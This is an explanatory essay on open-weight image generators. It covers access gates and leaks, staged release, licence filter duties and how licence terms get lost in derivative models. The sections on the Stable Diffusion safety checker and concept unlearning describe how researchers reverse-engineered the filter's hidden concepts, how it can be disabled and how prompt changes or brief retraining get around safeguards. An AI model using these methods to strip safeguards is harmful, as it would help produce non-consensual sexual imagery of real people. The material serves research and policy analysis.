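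That study uses the leak as a natural experiment on the market for paintings in China. The leaked model made only anime-style images, so the leak should have affected anime artists but not painters in other styles. The study's internet search data suggest that image generators had not affected this market before the leak. NovelAI is a clearer case than Stable Diffusion of a leak that changed who could use a model, because NovelAI, unlike Stable Diffusion's developer, was not planning to release its model within days.

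Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, had never given the public permission to distribute its files, so it had a stronger claim against people who shared them than a company that had given permission. It sent GitHub a takedown notice about repositories that linked to its software. In the notice, Anlatan said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. GitHub can remove a page after such a notice, but that does not stop the user from putting up another.

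A commenter in the version 1.5 thread argued that anyone was free to share NovelAI's model because it was derived from Stable Diffusion and so had the same licence. This is probably wrong, because the OpenRAIL licence lets the makers of derivatives add their own terms and does not require them to publish their models.

The closest parallel to Stable Diffusion's research stage is Meta's first LLaMA model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that researchers filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence before downloading the weights. The weights leaked soon afterwards, and US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's release strategy. Meta, unlike Stability AI, had not announced that everyone would have the same files within weeks.

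### When somebody reads the applications

A developer who approves requests by hand can turn people away, as Meta does. According to *Hugging Face*, Meta's guide to downloading Llama models, applicants fill in their details and accept the licence, then wait for a review that can take up to a few days.

Two refusals involving SAM 3.1, a Meta model that marks out the objects in images, show what such a review can mean for an applicant. liangzi001, who describes himself as an independent developer in China, wanted to use it to separate the parts of characters and props for 3D artwork. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, he wrote that Meta had rejected him without stating a reason. Hugging Face lets model authors include a reason of up to 200 characters with a rejection but doesn't require one.

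A rejected user cannot apply again unless the author resets the request, so liangzi001 could not correct any mistake in his form. He appealed in public, linked to his project and promised not to redistribute the weights or use them for surveillance or weapons. Another rejected applicant, hallowheart, listed the Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation and said the model was for academic research on robots.

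Both applicants mentioned a connection with China, which may be why Meta refused them, but two posts are not enough to show that Meta has such a policy. The refusals stopped both from downloading the model from Meta's page. Both had told Meta who they were and what they wanted the model for. Someone planning to misuse the model could have given false details, and a reviewer who sees only a form and a profile may not be able to tell.

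Even a careful reviewer can control only who downloads the files from the developer's own page. If one approved person republishes them elsewhere, anyone can download them there, including people who were rejected or never applied. This risk grows with the number of recipients. If each approved person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing the files, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 percent for 10 people, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000.

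Nobody knows how likely each recipient is to leak a model, but the chance must be higher when thousands of people are impatient to try it. A developer can lower it by choosing recipients carefully, or perhaps by giving each of them a slightly different copy so that a leak can be traced. But a programme meant to serve a whole research community needs many recipients. Manual approval is therefore better suited to sharing a model with a dozen testing laboratories than to keeping it within a profession.

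### Did the gate matter?

Casper and colleagues conclude that Stability AI's attempt to restrict access "mattered very little" because the weights leaked. The outcome supports their conclusion, but even without the leak, the public would still have had the weights on 22 August.

Casper and colleagues nonetheless argue for gates in the same essay. They compare Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, whose users also had to give an email address and explain why they wanted access, and at first had to wait for it. They thought OpenAI's measures had worked very well. The sign-up forms were similar, but researchers approved for Stable Diffusion received the model itself, while OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights and could still filter or ban an approved user who had lied.

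Casper and colleagues argue that restrictions can hinder abuse "by adding friction" even if a determined person could get round them, but that a system is only as restricted as its easiest route of access. Together, these claims suggest that an application form deters casual users only until they can find another copy through a search engine. Users can also get round the form by using a different model. Casper and colleagues blame OpenAI as well as Stability AI, arguing that OpenAI had shown such an image generator was possible and published many details of how it worked, which helped others build one without the same controls.

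The strongest argument that supporters of restricted access make is about time. They accept that somebody would eventually have released a generator capable of making abusive images, but object that the release came less than five months after DALL-E 2, before regulators or safety researchers could prepare. Later developments make this objection more persuasive. Kamachee and colleagues note that DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a person's appearance from three to five photographs, came out in September 2022. Ordinary people with a few pictures online then became possible targets, as celebrities already were.

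### The case for staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and uses the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms. OpenAI did this with its text model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the process. Staging may have worked, or GPT-2 may not have been much use to anyone with bad intentions, but the finding alone doesn't show which.

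Solaiman describes Stable Diffusion as an attempted staged release and argues that the leak of its weights is a reason to guard weights better in the early stages. She also notes that serious research on a model's effects generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The stage before Stable Diffusion's public release was very short by that standard. Stability AI did use data from its beta test to prepare the release, which came with the safety checker.

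Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight language models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that a developer should widen access in stages, and only when evidence supports it, because a release can't be undone. It suggests three intermediate steps: access through a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders, such as people who fix security flaws. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safer to publish after those defenders have had time to prepare.

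The first two of these steps avoid the weakness of Stable Diffusion's research stage because users never receive the files. A researcher could test the model, and even adapt it, without being able to leak it. But some research needs the weights themselves, such as studying how easily someone could retrain a model to remove its safeguards. For that work, a developer still has to trust someone with a copy.

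Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, and that every expansion of access also increases the number of people who could misuse them. It adds that access has to widen quickly from one stage to the next, or defenders will be learning about models that are already out of date. Critics of gates could also object that artists and independent developers such as liangzi001 are unlikely to be vetted as defenders, so they would wait longest for tools that most of them would use harmlessly.

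The company also compares each new model with what people can already download. It released its language models Inkling and Inkling-Small after internal tests, work by four outside organisations and an attempt to bring out the worst behaviour through fine-tuning. It concluded from the results that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. By the same standard, there is little reason to gate an image generator that is no better at producing abusive images than several ungated ones. There is more reason to hold back one that makes such images easier to produce or harder to recognise as fake, but only until an ungated model can do the same.

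The argument about defenders is also harder to apply to images. Thinking Machines Lab's main example is cybersecurity, where a company with early access to a model can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers find them. Someone whose photographs are online can't make a similar repair. The extra time would mostly help hosts, police and researchers who build detectors, and a developer would have to involve them before publishing the weights. Stability AI had thousands of people test Stable Diffusion before its release, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the beta test included deliberate attempts to make NCII.

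## Can a content filter stay in place once the weights are public?

Stable Diffusion's licence and download form relied on users keeping their word, but its safety checker inspected each finished picture and could withhold it regardless of what the user had promised. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) traced the checker to a code change made three days before the public release, so researchers who already had the weights had first received them without it. The checker was undocumented, so Rando and colleagues had to work out what it did from the code.

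### From picture to black square

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, which here is a list of 768 numbers. A picture and a phrase that describes it well get vectors that point in similar directions. The check has four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion makes the complete image.
2. CLIP turns the image into a vector.
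3. The code compares this vector with 17 stored vectors, each representing a concept to block, such as nudity.
4. If the image is too close to any of the 17, the code replaces it with a black square.

The code measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image vector x and a concept vector c:

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| × |c|)

Multiplying each number in x by the matching number in c and adding up the results gives x · c. The length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in x. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the code withholds the image if its cosine with any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

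In an invented example with three-number vectors, the image is (2, 1, 2) and the concept is (3, 0, −2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. The vectors' lengths are 3 and about 3.61, so the cosine is 2 / 10.82, or about 0.185. If the threshold is 0.19, the cosine is below it and the user gets the picture.

Three more stored vectors represent young children. If an image is close enough to one of them, the code lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The threshold in the example would drop to 0.18, and the same picture would come out black. Rando and colleagues describe this adjustment backwards in their appendix's summary of the code, but their main text is correct and matches the code Boykis quotes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*.

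### What the checker looked for

The download contained the 17 vectors but not the words behind them, so users could not look up what the checker was meant to block. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long word lists through CLIP and looking for matches, which took about a minute on a processor that rents for less than a dollar. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. The developers told the researchers that hiding the words was meant to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

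The checker's 17 concepts were all sexual, so it did not block violence or gore, even in pictures of children. Nothing stopped users from making realistic pictures of real people. Simple changes to a prompt also got some sexual images past the checker, in one case about half the time.

The missing documentation mattered most to people who built products on the model. A company making a drawing app for children might have relied on the checker and could only have learned by testing it that it ignored gore. Rando and colleagues make the same complaint about OpenAI, which described DALL-E 2's filter in general terms without listing what it blocked. But they could take Stable Diffusion's filter apart because its code was public. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* gives as a reason for open release that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood".

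### False alarms

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker withheld 8 of the 15 results, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump in the prompt with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it withheld nothing. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the blocked concepts. The checker blocked some abstract images too, and Boykis got a black square instead of an illustration with dolphins.

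These are anecdotes, and Rando and colleagues did not measure an overall error rate. But Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, also found that the checker raised too many false alarms to be used in image-editing experiments, while still considering it suitable for warning users.

A user who asks for dolphins and gets a black square has a good reason to turn the filter off, as does a painter who works with nudes or a museum that wants variations on a classical statue. Removing the filter therefore doesn't show that someone meant to abuse anyone. Frequent false alarms also lead people the filter was never meant to stop to turn it off, which leaves them without protection against the occasional explicit picture they didn't ask for.

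### Who decides whether the filter runs

The checker runs last, once the complete picture is in the computer's memory. The network that made the picture works without the checker's result, so whoever operates the computer can choose not to run the checker. Kamachee and colleagues write that people who downloaded the system could disable its filter "trivially".

Tying the filter more closely to the rest of the program would make little difference, because anyone with the weights and a description of the model can write another program that leaves the filter out.

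Stability AI's release announcement described the checker as a classifier "included by default" that removed outputs the user might not want, and added that its parameters "can be readily adjusted". Like the safe-search setting on a search engine, it helps people who want to avoid sexual images, and it probably also stops some who would not bother to change a default.

### Licences that make filtering a duty

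Stable Diffusion's OpenRAIL licence does not require anyone to keep the safety checker. Turning it off breaks none of the licence's eleven rules on use, although what a person then does with the model might break one.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users to filter or review images from FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. The filters must prevent "unlawful or infringing content", and users who review images instead must check for such content before anyone distributes or displays them. Users may run the company's filters or find their own. The licence also forbids them to remove any protection the company uses in connection with the model or to "enable functionality disabled by FLUX Model". The second ban arguably covers retraining a model to undo its safety training.

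The licence does not specify who should do the review, so a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague could review the images himself. If he never shows them to anyone, he could argue that he distributed nothing and so had nothing to review. He would still breach the licence's separate ban on generating NCII, so the filter clause adds little to that ban for a private user.

A filter requirement in a licence has more effect on businesses, because a firm with lawyers and insurers will take the consequences of a breach seriously. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* and *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* impose the same choice between filters and review on paying customers. Under the non-commercial licence, any breach automatically ends the user's rights, and a user who fails to install a required filter must cover Black Forest Labs' losses from resulting claims.

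Black Forest Labs applied the rule before FLUX.2. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, a page for an earlier image editor, already lists it. But the rule does not cover every model the company publishes. On the card for its smaller klein model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the company only encourages people to use filters, because it cannot require them under the Apache licence. FLUX 3 Image Klein, from October 2026, has another licence, the FLUX Kommunity License.

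### Noticing that a filter is missing

Black Forest Labs reserves the right to contact "known deployers" of FLUX.2 [dev], its 32-billion-parameter model, at random to check that they have filters or a review process. This comes from the company's model card, as reproduced in Unsloth's mirror, *FLUX.2 dev*. A random check can work on a firm that runs a public image service, because Black Forest Labs can find the firm and ask it for evidence.

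Black Forest Labs can't enforce its filter requirement against people it doesn't know about. Unsloth, a software company, republished the model so that people could download it without passing the access gate on Hugging Face. Unsloth kept the weights and the terms unchanged, so the filter requirement still applies, but people who download its copy don't give Black Forest Labs their names.

A private user's breach would come to light only if somebody inspected the computer or reported its owner. An abusive picture found online is weak evidence of a breach, because another model may have made it and because filters miss some pictures even when they are running. A watermark could identify the model. The code for FLUX.2 includes an example of a watermark hidden in the pixels, but it runs on the user's machine, and the user can leave it out, just like the filter.

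### Training on filtered data

Safeguards in the weights avoid the problem of users removing a separate filter. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used an automatic classifier to find and remove adult images from the training data.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the images were removed to protect children. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can combine the two, even if its training data contained no images of abuse. Mostaque concluded that an open model could include only one of the two: "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". Black Forest Labs says it filters its own data for a similar reason, to stop users from combining lawful features into an unlawful picture.

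Many users were angry and accused Stability AI of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from painting particular things. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for drawings of imaginary adults, which make up a good deal of what people want from such models. It is less persuasive for realistic pictures of real people, because a brush does not let an unskilled person produce a convincing fake photograph in seconds.

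Mostaque answered that users could add adult content back by further training. This was a fair reply to the charge of censorship, but with it he also conceded that the measure would not stop anyone determined to generate such content. He told critics that removing something from a trained model is hard and adding it is much easier.

Users were also upset that version 2.0 no longer imitated certain living artists or drew celebrities well. Mostaque said Stability AI had not removed the artists and celebrities on purpose. It had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, which guided the earlier versions, with a CLIP model trained on public data that contained fewer of both. Fortune (2022) described it as reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

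This second change makes it harder to tell why people built so much less on version 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual models based on the 1.x versions on Civitai and 186 based on 2.x, a 199-fold difference. Their ratios of sexual to other models, 0.49 and 0.20, imply that non-sexual models also fell about 81-fold, from about 75,700 to 930. The filtering probably accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5, but the missing artists may explain part of the 81-fold drop.

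### Suppressing a concept after training

Concept unlearning, which trains a finished model further to suppress a concept, is much cheaper than training a new model on cleaner data. But the model may still contain much of what it learned about the concept, so a little more training could bring it back.

Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the research and describe most current methods as brittle. Hostile prompts or brief retraining on a few examples can partly defeat them. A method from Abdalla and colleagues (2025) withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining and still let the model learn from harmless images. A safeguard that blocked all further training would stop artists and companies from adapting the model.

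This figure is hard to compare with Casper's much lower estimate because steps vary in size, and the number needed depends on the training images and on how the tester decides that the concept has returned. At an assumed speed of one step a second, a home computer would finish 2,500 steps in about 42 minutes, so the skill and images needed may deter more people than the computing does.

### Black Forest Labs' safety training

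Black Forest Labs used both methods for FLUX.2. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known CSAM from the training data, and later ran several rounds of safety training that covered uploaded photographs as well as typed descriptions.

The outside testers at Cinder tested both routes. With uploaded photographs, for example, they asked the models to undress clothed people or make them look younger. They tested each model at several stages of training, so the company could see what each round had achieved. They also gave the same requests to models from other firms, and Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 did worst.

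The test design is better than most in this field, but Black Forest Labs paid for the work and published the results itself. It also reports each model's failure rate only relative to the worst model. A model that fails a tenth as often might fail on 5 percent of requests or on 0.5 percent, which would be about 50 failures or 5 for someone who tries a thousand times at home.

Black Forest Labs reports that ordinary moderation can nearly eliminate the failures that remain, but this helps only where someone keeps the moderation running.

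The company also expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, but it has not measured this. That is the most important gap in the evidence, because people who want sexual images usually turn to modified versions. The company promotes the same models as easy to modify and calls the small klein model ideal for fine-tuning. Standard tools could train LoRAs for FLUX 3 Image Klein on the day of its release.

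### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues examined whether developers' choices affect what people make. Their study, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, covers video because they saw open-weight video models in 2025 developing as image models had in 2022.

They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and grouped them into ten families. They then counted search results for each family in three places: six Reddit forums, half of them devoted to sexual content; models on Civitai and on a site that archives its models; and videos on Civitai. For each family they calculated its share of the sexual results and its share of the rest. If sexual use followed general popularity, the two shares would be equal.

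They counted all sexual content as a stand-in for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems. The table shows the four families they identify as disproportionately sexual. Each cell gives the share of sexual results first and the share of other results second.

| Model family | Reddit search results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
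|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | 94.1% / 90.6% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | 4.9% / 3.3% |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% |

Sexual content is concentrated in a few model families. Two families account for about 86 percent of the results on the sexual Reddit forums, and Wan alone accounts for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai.

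The team then read the developers' technical reports to see what they had done to prevent this. Four of the ten mentioned filtering training data, one described safety measures after training, and one mentioned testing for sexual content. None described a staged release or a test of what happened when someone retrained the model. Five of the ten licences mentioned NCII. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing. Developers may have taken precautions that their English-language reports don't mention, but outsiders can't check.

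### Could popularity explain the pattern?

Wan's popularity explains most of its dominance among sexual videos on Civitai. It was used to make 94.1 percent of them, but also 90.6 percent of the other videos. Most people who wanted a good open video model in late 2025 chose Wan, whatever kind of video they wanted to make.

The figures for Civitai models and for Reddit are harder to explain in this way. Wan's share of sexual results was 1.5 times its share of other results for Civitai models, and 2.5 times for Reddit. However, the researchers searched Reddit for words such as "mochi" and "cosmos", which are names of video models but also ordinary words, so a picture of a rice cake or a galaxy on a general AI art forum could have counted as a mention. Such errors would inflate the non-sexual results for those models, which would lower Wan's share of non-sexual results and overstate its ratio.

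The three measures also give different results. LTX-Video had more than twice its expected share of sexual models on Civitai but a small fraction of its expected share on Reddit. HunyuanVideo had more than its expected share of sexual content only in the count of videos. The study covers ten families and doesn't adjust for picture quality, release date or hardware requirements, so it can't separate the effect of safeguards from that of everything else that makes a model attractive.

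Even the few safeguards that developers reported don't correlate closely with use. Alibaba said it had filtered all of Wan's training data for sexual content, but Wan still ranked first. Alibaba gave no details, so the filter may have been weak, or users may have further trained the model on sexual content. Stable Video Diffusion's licence covers NCII at length, but the model had the largest share of results on the sexual forums.

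Adjusting for popularity can also hide an effect of weak safeguards, because they may be one cause of a model's popularity. Complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggest that some people choose a model for all their work partly because it makes sexual images. The study shows where sexual content comes from, and its main evidence that developers can change this is still the comparison of the two Stable Diffusion versions.

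### The argument from friction

Kamachee and colleagues defend safeguards in the weights much as Casper and colleagues defended access gates, by arguing that obstacles reduce harm even if a determined person can overcome them. They also reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's safeguards are pointless once another company has released a model without any.

Their main comparison is with online piracy. Pirated films are always available to someone who looks hard enough, yet studies they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is encouraging for efforts to reduce NCII because many people who make it are teenagers, who may act on impulse and give up if the first attempt fails. But someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute to buy, as a film pirate does, and may keep looking.

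Retraining also differs from piracy in who has to do the work. One skilled person can undo a model's safeguards in a weekend and upload the result, and everyone else then only has to download a file. The original safeguards stop these other users only while no modified version is available, either because nobody has published one or because hosts keep removing it. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a small number of people modify models and others turn the results into simple "nudify" apps, and they call on hosts as well as developers to act.

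Older models also weaken the effect. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 could stay with 1.5, so the filtering may have moved sexual use to another model without reducing the total, which nobody has measured. The case for making abuse harder is stronger when a new model is much better than its predecessors. If the most realistic generator is hard to misuse, people who want to make NCII have to accept less convincing fakes or do more work, rather than getting the improvement on the day of release.

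Early choices about training data are also hard to reverse. The LAION collection of images, which Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use them.

A developer could keep more control by publishing only some of a model's layers and running the rest on its own server, which Kamachee and colleagues list as a possible intermediate stage of release. No one could then make a picture without the developer's cooperation, and a filter on the server would stay in place. But users could no longer work offline or in private, and many of them want open weights for those reasons.

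A fairer test of friction would follow a good, widely used model whose developer had tried hard to suppress sexual images. FLUX.2 [klein] is a candidate. Its small base version alone had 229,349 downloads in one month, and its permissive licence lets people retrain it. Researchers could calculate the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models built on it and compare that with the ratios of 0.49 and 0.20 for Stable Diffusion.

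## Do licence terms survive when a model is copied and modified?

The flow-down clause in an OpenRAIL licence requires anyone who passes on the model to keep the licence's use restrictions. Researchers have checked how often people comply by comparing the licence labels on models with the labels on what people built from them.

On Hugging Face, a licence label is a line of metadata in the model card, such as "apache-2.0" or "creativeml-openrail-m". The site shows it as a tag on the model's page. Researchers can collect millions of these labels automatically, but each label records only what the uploader typed or what software filled in.

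Many models have licence terms that could get lost. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found use restrictions on 12.1 percent of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face. The share was half that in their 2024 study, but the number of models with restrictions had nearly doubled. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, still ranked OpenRAIL as the third most common licence family, behind Apache and MIT, in *hugging face licensing* (2026).

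### From a base model to its derivatives

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licence labels across 320,065 links that uploaders had declared between a derivative and its parent model. The label changed in 14.98 percent of these links, or about 48,000 cases, so most derivatives had the same label as their parent.

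Most label changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The team put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84 percent followed it. Google's licence for its Gemma models came first and two OpenRAIL licences came fourth and fifth, while MIT was ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. Anyone who passes on a Gemma model has to include a copy of Google's terms. But relabelled Gemma derivatives were most often labelled Apache or MIT, which contain none of those terms.

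Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness could produce the same pattern. About 30 percent of derivatives have model cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", so software wrote at least part of the card and may have filled in the licence too. Derivatives' cards were about half as long as their parents', so a list of forbidden uses on the original card may disappear even if the licence label stays the same.

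### From a model to an application

Terms disappear much more often when someone builds a model into an app. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, searched GitHub for Python files containing the models' names, and checked that the code ran the model rather than just mentioning it. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 projects, so the main result describes popular models, not all 1.6 million.

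The team then scanned each project's licence files and used rules to decide whether the licences conflicted with the model's label. The most important rule is that an app using a model with an AI-specific licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama, must include the model's terms, even if the app's own code has a different licence. An app with only an MIT or Apache licence breaks this rule.

Of 362,424 links between a model and an app, 128,568 (35.5 percent) involved conflicting licences. In 84.9 percent of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the app had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of apps built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind.

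The overall rate depends heavily on that one rule. Without the conflicts between AI-specific and permissive licences, it would be 5.3 percent. Jewitt and colleagues also tested the same links against two older sets of rules, one from the European Union, which flagged 3.2 percent, and one from an earlier study, which flagged 1.1 percent. These rates are lower mainly because neither set covers AI-specific licences properly.

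The rule may also be too strict for many of these apps. A typical Python program probably contains only the model's name and downloads the files from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Whether the programmer has then distributed the model is debatable, and an MIT label on the programmer's own code may be accurate. The user may still miss the terms, because the download happens in the background and doesn't require opening the model's page.

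The scan could also miss terms that an app developer did pass on. It covered licence and notice files on GitHub, but a company that runs an image generator as a website would normally list forbidden uses in the site's terms of service.

### Labels without the licence text

Even a correctly labelled model may come without the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive licence) included this text. These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices.

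The sample contained 28,724 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an app, with a permissive licence label at all three stages. The team counted the full licence text as present if a scanner matched at least 90 percent of it. By that test, 4.2 percent of models (171 of 4,077) had the text, compared with 91.9 percent of the 16,408 apps. Both the text and a copyright notice were present in 3.2 percent of models and 74.2 percent of apps.

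The two sites' customs probably explain much of the gap. GitHub users expect a separate licence file in every project, whereas Hugging Face users choose a licence in the model card's metadata and often don't add the licence text. Large companies also leave it out. None of Stability AI's six permissively labelled items in the sample included the text, and neither did any of Unsloth's 11.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that people who reuse such a model may fall outside the licence and have no permission. That seems unlikely to affect many users in practice. Apache 2.0 has the same wording everywhere, and a developer who labels its own model "apache-2.0" would struggle to argue that it had granted no licence. The duty to include the licence text also applies only to people who redistribute a model, not to its original owner, so some of the 95.8 percent broke no rule.

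The team also tested whether apps repeated a model's copyright notice when there was one to copy. Among 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an app, the app repeated the notice in 121, or 5.75 percent. The method looked for the exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it would miss a rephrased notice.

The audit left out OpenRAIL models, for which missing licence text would matter more because a user can't tell from a licence label which eleven uses Attachment A forbids.

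### Definite labels on top of unknown rights

Someone can also attach a clear licence to work whose original terms nobody knows. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "unknown laundering" in *Don't Trust the Label*. They followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to app, and in 91,067 of them (39 percent), an item with no identifiable licence led to one with a definite licence.

That figure includes many chains that start from the same few datasets. The top tenth of datasets without a licence accounted for 89.5 percent of the links from such datasets to labelled models. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection for training image-recognition systems, fed 243 models and through them 1,709 apps. The count therefore measures how many apps depend on poorly documented data, not how many people removed a licence. It is also disputed whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

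The study separately examined 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage. It sorted licences into broad categories and counted a loss if any category disappeared at the next stage. By this test, 37.5 percent of chains lost at least one category. Some of those losses may be lawful, because a permissive licence lets people put a derivative under stricter terms. The test can also miss real losses, since it puts OpenRAIL and Llama licences in the same category and would not count a loss if one replaced the other.

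AI-specific licences survived 4.2 percent of the steps from model to app, and 77.9 percent of those steps ended in a permissive licence. The survival rate is ten times that in the team's 2025 audit, which used a different sample, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for apps in general. Both rates are very low, but all three audits come from one group at Queen's University in Canada and use the same scanner, so they don't independently confirm each other.

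### How much of this concerns image models?

None of the three audits reports results for image generators separately or gives their share of its sample. The 2025 audit covers popular models of every kind. Both 2026 audits include only models whose uploaders declared their training data, and uploaders do this for 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face. This requirement probably excludes most LoRAs, because someone who trains one on 20 photographs is unlikely to have a public dataset to declare.

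All three also find apps by searching public GitHub code for a Hugging Face model's name. They would miss a LoRA that someone downloads from Civitai and loads from a folder, and any commercial app with private code.

The laundering study can also misclassify models with custom licences. Stability AI has published SDXL Turbo and Stable Video Diffusion under the label "other", with the actual terms in a separate file. The study treats "other" as unknown, so an image model with a detailed licence can count as having none.

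Two licences associated with Stable Diffusion, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M and OpenRAIL++-M, come near the start of Laufer and colleagues' ordering, which means that derivatives tended to change away from them. This is the closest thing to image-specific evidence, but the study doesn't give a rate for either licence. Some of the changes may also be harmless, because an uploader who switched to the general label "openrail", which comes later in the order, may have kept the same forbidden uses.

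An image model, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 [dev], had more declared derivatives than any other model. Laufer and colleagues published their data, so someone could work out how often licence labels changed among derivatives of FLUX and Stable Diffusion.

### An OpenRAIL model, an unlabelled LoRA and an MIT app

Suppose a developer publishes an image generator under the Stable Diffusion licence. A hobbyist trains a LoRA that imitates newspaper photographs from the 1970s and uploads it without choosing a licence. A programmer packages both in a free program for illustrating history textbooks and adds an MIT licence file.

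| Step | Duty to the next person | What the person includes | What the next person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the generator | None under the flow-down clause, because the developer sets the terms | The full licence and its label | Eleven forbidden uses |
| Hobbyist uploads the LoRA | Impose the same use restrictions and supply the licence | The LoRA and the name of the generator | No licence |
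| Programmer releases the app | Impose the same use restrictions and supply the licence | Both models and an MIT licence | No forbidden uses |

The last user is a political campaigner who makes a fake press photograph of a rival taking a bribe. The original licence forbids false content intended to harm someone, but the campaigner has seen only the MIT text, which has no such rule. Whether the original licence still binds the campaigner is a separate legal question.

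The hobbyist's duty comes from the generator's licence and still applies if the hobbyist leaves the licence field blank. A blank field also doesn't give anyone permission to use the LoRA, because people who attach no licence keep, by default, whatever copyright they have in their work. It isn't evidence of misuse either, since the hobbyist may have made only street scenes.

A LoRA needs its base model to work, so someone who downloads only the LoRA has to get the base model separately and may see the licence then. The app supplies both, so its users don't get that chance. The programmer can release the app's own code under MIT, but can't remove restrictions on somebody else's model. To comply, they could keep MIT for the code, add the OpenRAIL licence for the models and require users to accept its restrictions.

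The three audits would treat this app differently. The 2025 audit would report a conflict between the generator's licence and MIT. The permissive-washing audit would leave the app out, because neither of its models has a permissive label. If the hobbyist had declared a training dataset, the laundering study would count the step from the unlabelled LoRA to the MIT app as unknown laundering. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a study of language models, is more cautious and treats licence conflicts as signs of risk, not as proven violations.

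### What could keep the terms attached

Some researchers propose checking licences automatically, as programmers already do for ordinary software. For their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype called LicenseRec, which flags conflicts and suggests licences compatible with everything an app uses. It found at least one such licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and apps, but the researchers didn't test whether developers would adopt its suggestions. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024) presents a similar tool, MG Analyzer, which maps how the parts of a project fit together before looking for conflicts.

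A checker could warn the programmer about the generator's non-commercial licence before the app came out, but the programmer would still have to pick a different model for a commercial product. The checker also relies on accurate labels, and the LoRA has none.

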